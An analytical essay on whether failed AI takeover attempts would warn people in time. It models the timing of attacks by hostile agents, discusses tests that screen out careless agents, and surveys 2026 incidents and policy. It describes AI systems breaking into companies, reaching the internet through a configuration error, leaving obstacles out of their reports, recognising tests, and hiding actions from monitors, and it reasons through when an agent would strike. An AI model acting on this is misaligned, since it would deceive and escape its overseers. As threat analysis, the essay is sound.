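Some people expect the first attacks to fail and defenders to learn from them. Hostile agents will vary in skill and judgement, so the first one to act will probably be weak or reckless. Its failure will alert everyone, and people will strengthen their defences before a more capable hostile agent appears. If this is right, people will be better prepared than the premise about defence implies.

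### The most overconfident agent goes first

The blogger titotal (2024) turns this objection into a simple model in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*. The title refers to an online game video in which a player called Leeroy Jenkins charges a group of monsters while his team is still planning the attack, and gets the whole team killed.

In the model, 1,000 agents secretly plan to take over the world. Each needs ten years to gather enough resources for, say, an 80% chance of winning, but none knows this, so each makes its own estimate, waits that long and then attacks. The estimates follow a bell curve with an average of ten years and a standard deviation of two. Most agents are roughly right, but the one with the lowest estimate attacks first. In titotal's simulations, the first attack most often comes after about 3.8 years, when the attacker is far from ready.

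Each hostile agent's estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, so the chance that none of N agents attacks too early is 0.5^N.

| Hostile agents | Median time of the first attack | Chance that no agent attacks too early |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 50% |
| 3 | 8.4 years | 12.5% |
| 10 | 7.0 years | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 3.6 years | practically zero |

In the model, very early warning requires many hostile agents, while the argument from a few harmful agents requires only one. This is a problem for anyone who uses the model against that argument. Titotal accepts that there would be few warnings if hostile agents were rare, but adds that many other agents could help people fight them. The objection from early warning would then depend on help from the harmless majority.

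The model also assumes that the agents make their estimates independently. A thousand instances of one AI model might all make the same estimate, in which case they belong in the first row of the table, not the last.

In a second version, developers release better and better agents over five years. The preparation time an agent needs falls from ten years to one, and the standard deviation of its estimate of that time falls from three years to one. Across 10,000 simulations, the first attack came after a median of 1.7 years and was typically 7.6 years too early.

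A well-prepared agent can still strike first under other assumptions. Titotal also spreads the releases over 50 years, during which the preparation time falls from 100 years to one and the standard deviation falls from ten years to a tenth of a year. An agent released at the start that is too optimistic by three standard deviations still waits 70 years. The last agents need only one year, so they attack in about year 51, before any of the early ones. But if the first agents need 70 years rather than 100, the same error leads one of them to attack in year 40, which gives people a warning. The order depends on how fast agents improve and how badly the early ones misjudge their chances.

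Titotal does not present these numbers as predictions, and accepts that the reasoning fails if an agent goes from harmless to world-destroying almost immediately.

The model is about taking over the world, and an agent that fails at that may still kill thousands of people. Titotal makes this point to sceptics who dismiss AI takeover as impossible. Because a failed attempt that gives warning could itself do serious harm, the objection is much stronger against claims about existential catastrophe than against claims about serious harm.

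### Would a capable agent wait?

A very capable agent might give no warning because it would wait to attack until it was almost certain to win. *Will there be warning shots?*, an essay on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that an AI able to kill everyone would not make clumsy mistakes that let people shut it down at the last moment. Any warning would have to come from a much less intelligent system. Titotal would agree, but expects some of those less intelligent systems to attack.

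If an agent waits to attack, people may discover or replace it, or a rival with other goals may get ahead of it. Suppose the agent has a 2% chance of success today and would have a 50% chance in a year, if it is still free to act by then. Attacking now is better for the agent only if its chance of remaining free is below 4%, because 4% of 50% is 2%. An agent that judges its position correctly will therefore usually wait.

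An agent might still act early if it knows that its developer will replace it next month, which makes k almost zero. Even then, it has little reason to gamble if it expects its successor to share its goals. An agent might also act early because it misjudges its chances of success. If the agent in the example believed it had a 40% chance today, it would attack unless it thought k was at least 80%.

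The third reason is that many agents will want much less than control of the world. Titotal points out that far more people would like to rob Fort Knox or take over a large company than rule the world, and these goals are easier, so AI-assisted attempts at them should come sooner. Agents with good intentions could also frighten people by accident, for example if a military drone mistook a group of paintball players for enemy soldiers.

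The incidents of 2026 fit this third reason best. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to score well on a test, so they had no reason to wait until they could defeat humanity. Their carelessness shows that some failures come early, but it is weak evidence of how an agent with a long-term plan would behave.

### Testing may leave only the careful agents

Developers try to find misbehaving agents before release, and careless agents are the easiest to find. Testing could therefore remove the agents that would have given a warning and leave the ones that would not.

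Suppose 900 of 1,000 hostile agents are careless and 100 are careful, and tests catch 99% of the careless ones but only 10% of the careful ones. About nine careless agents and 90 careful ones remain. The careful share has risen from one tenth to about nine tenths, but a premature attack is still likely because nine careless agents remain. If there are only ten hostile agents, nine of them careless, the same tests have a 91% chance of catching all nine careless agents and a 90% chance of missing the careful one. As with titotal's model, a warning is least likely when there are few hostile agents.

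A careless agent that fails a test also gives a warning, and does far less harm than one that attacks. The value of the warning depends on how the developer responds. Finding and removing the cause may make the careful agents harmless too, but training the model only until the bad behaviour stops appearing in tests may just make it better at passing them. *If Anyone Builds It* says that AI companies only train the behaviour away, because nobody understands the inside of a model well enough to find and remove the cause. It contrasts them with NASA, whose engineers traced the probable cause of the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967 and then redesigned the spacecraft.

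Recent models seem to be getting better at recognising tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, a model it released in November 2026. The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Thezvi thinks similar scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading over time. Greater awareness of tests makes a good result weaker evidence than it used to be, but does not show that the model is hostile.

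### From warning to action

People may see a warning and do very little. If Anyone Builds It recalls that around 2010, some people thought the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in experiments, and it describes the response as "a collective shrug". It also cites COVID-19. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus escaped from a laboratory. Even the possibility might have led governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, but as of August 2025 there was no global ban.

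*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post that favours halting the development of more capable AI, lists what must be true for an event to change policy. The event must be likely, and it must happen early enough, suddenly and unexpectedly. It must make a strong impression, and people must blame AI for it and turn against further AI development. Somebody must also have a suitable policy ready.

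A pandemic created with the help of AI would certainly get people's attention, but investigators might never establish that AI was involved. Researchers still don't know where the 1918 flu began. Governments might also respond by spending more on AI for medicine. A cyberattack would be easier to trace to AI, but people are used to cyberattacks. The most noticeable ones disrupt daily life, like the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which led to fuel shortages in the southeastern United States. The post concludes that there may well be no warning that prompts an adequate response.

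The post counts a response as adequate only if it restrains AI development enough to help prevent an existential catastrophe. A cyberattack that led hospitals to repair their networks but did nothing to slow AI would fail as a warning by this high standard, even though the repairs might prevent the next attack from causing serious harm.

### A clear warning that came too late

A drastic response can fail too. In the Washington exercise that Krueger describes, the players got an obvious warning and spent months shutting down AI worldwide, but most of them still judged that they had lost to the one system that escaped. They expected it to gain power eventually, perhaps by hacking or by manipulating people, and they had made this easier by switching off every AI that might have been able to compete with it.

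An exercise like this can reveal gaps in people's plans. A worldwide shutdown may take months, it has to include copies that nobody knows about, and it can shut down AI systems that defenders rely on. Governments could prepare for all three problems, for example by deciding in advance which trusted systems to keep running.

But the exercise cannot show how likely any of this is, because players with different beliefs might have reached a different result. These players also ended the game with a judgement about the future instead of playing it out. A real escaped system might have struggled, since the shutdown would also have left it with few working computers to steal.

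### What changed after the incidents of 2026

The incidents of summer 2026 are a real but mild test of whether people learn from early failures. They were sudden, and companies traced most of them to their own models, but they caused no known deaths. Some warnings also came late. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal inquired about it.

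Anthropic paused some of its training over the summer, as Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1. By then, OpenAI had set teams of agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, and had fixed the previously unknown flaws the agents found. It had also barred the models from the internet, and this ban continued after training resumed.

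OpenAI also decided in late September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. It said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than two months later, on November 17.

Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 with tighter limits on help with hacking and a new central system called Control Room, which monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. But GPT-6.2 Astra omits obstacles from its reports on its work more often than GPT-6 Astra did. A similar problem was one of OpenAI's reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra anyway and says it is investigating the cause.

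Anthropic went further in October, when it began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Such arrangements are new, and in September Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what these evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it.

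On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, so it is weak evidence that the company learns from failure. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The company has fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research projects have continued during the delay.

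How much a six-week delay matters depends on the speed of development. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that speed, a company that stopped all work for six weeks and then resumed would make about as much progress in 12 weeks as it would have made at the old speed without stopping.

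Government action has been slower. The White House accord of September 29 commits six companies to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

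CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the companies and the government set dates for some of these commitments. The companies agreed to have the internal team and the auditor in place by the end of December, and minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027. More than two months after the signing, much of the accord had still not been carried out. Amodei now argues that only a law would make every company comply.

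So far, the measures that changed how companies work have lasted longer than the measures that stopped work. This supports a limited version of the objection, in which a failure leads a company to prevent similar failures but does not slow it or its competitors for long. A disaster that killed people might produce a much stronger response. A few months is too short to judge laws and audits, which usually take longer.

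Some of the lasting measures would work less well than others against a more careful agent. Blocking a model's internet access restricts careless and patient agents alike, unless they find a way around the block. Monitoring depends more on the agent's mistakes. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a weakness at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards on its released products, but The Straits Times reported in October that the two organisations had not verified the repairs. OpenAI also monitors the reasoning that its models write out as they work, but it says in the report thezvi quotes that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this monitoring in some tests.
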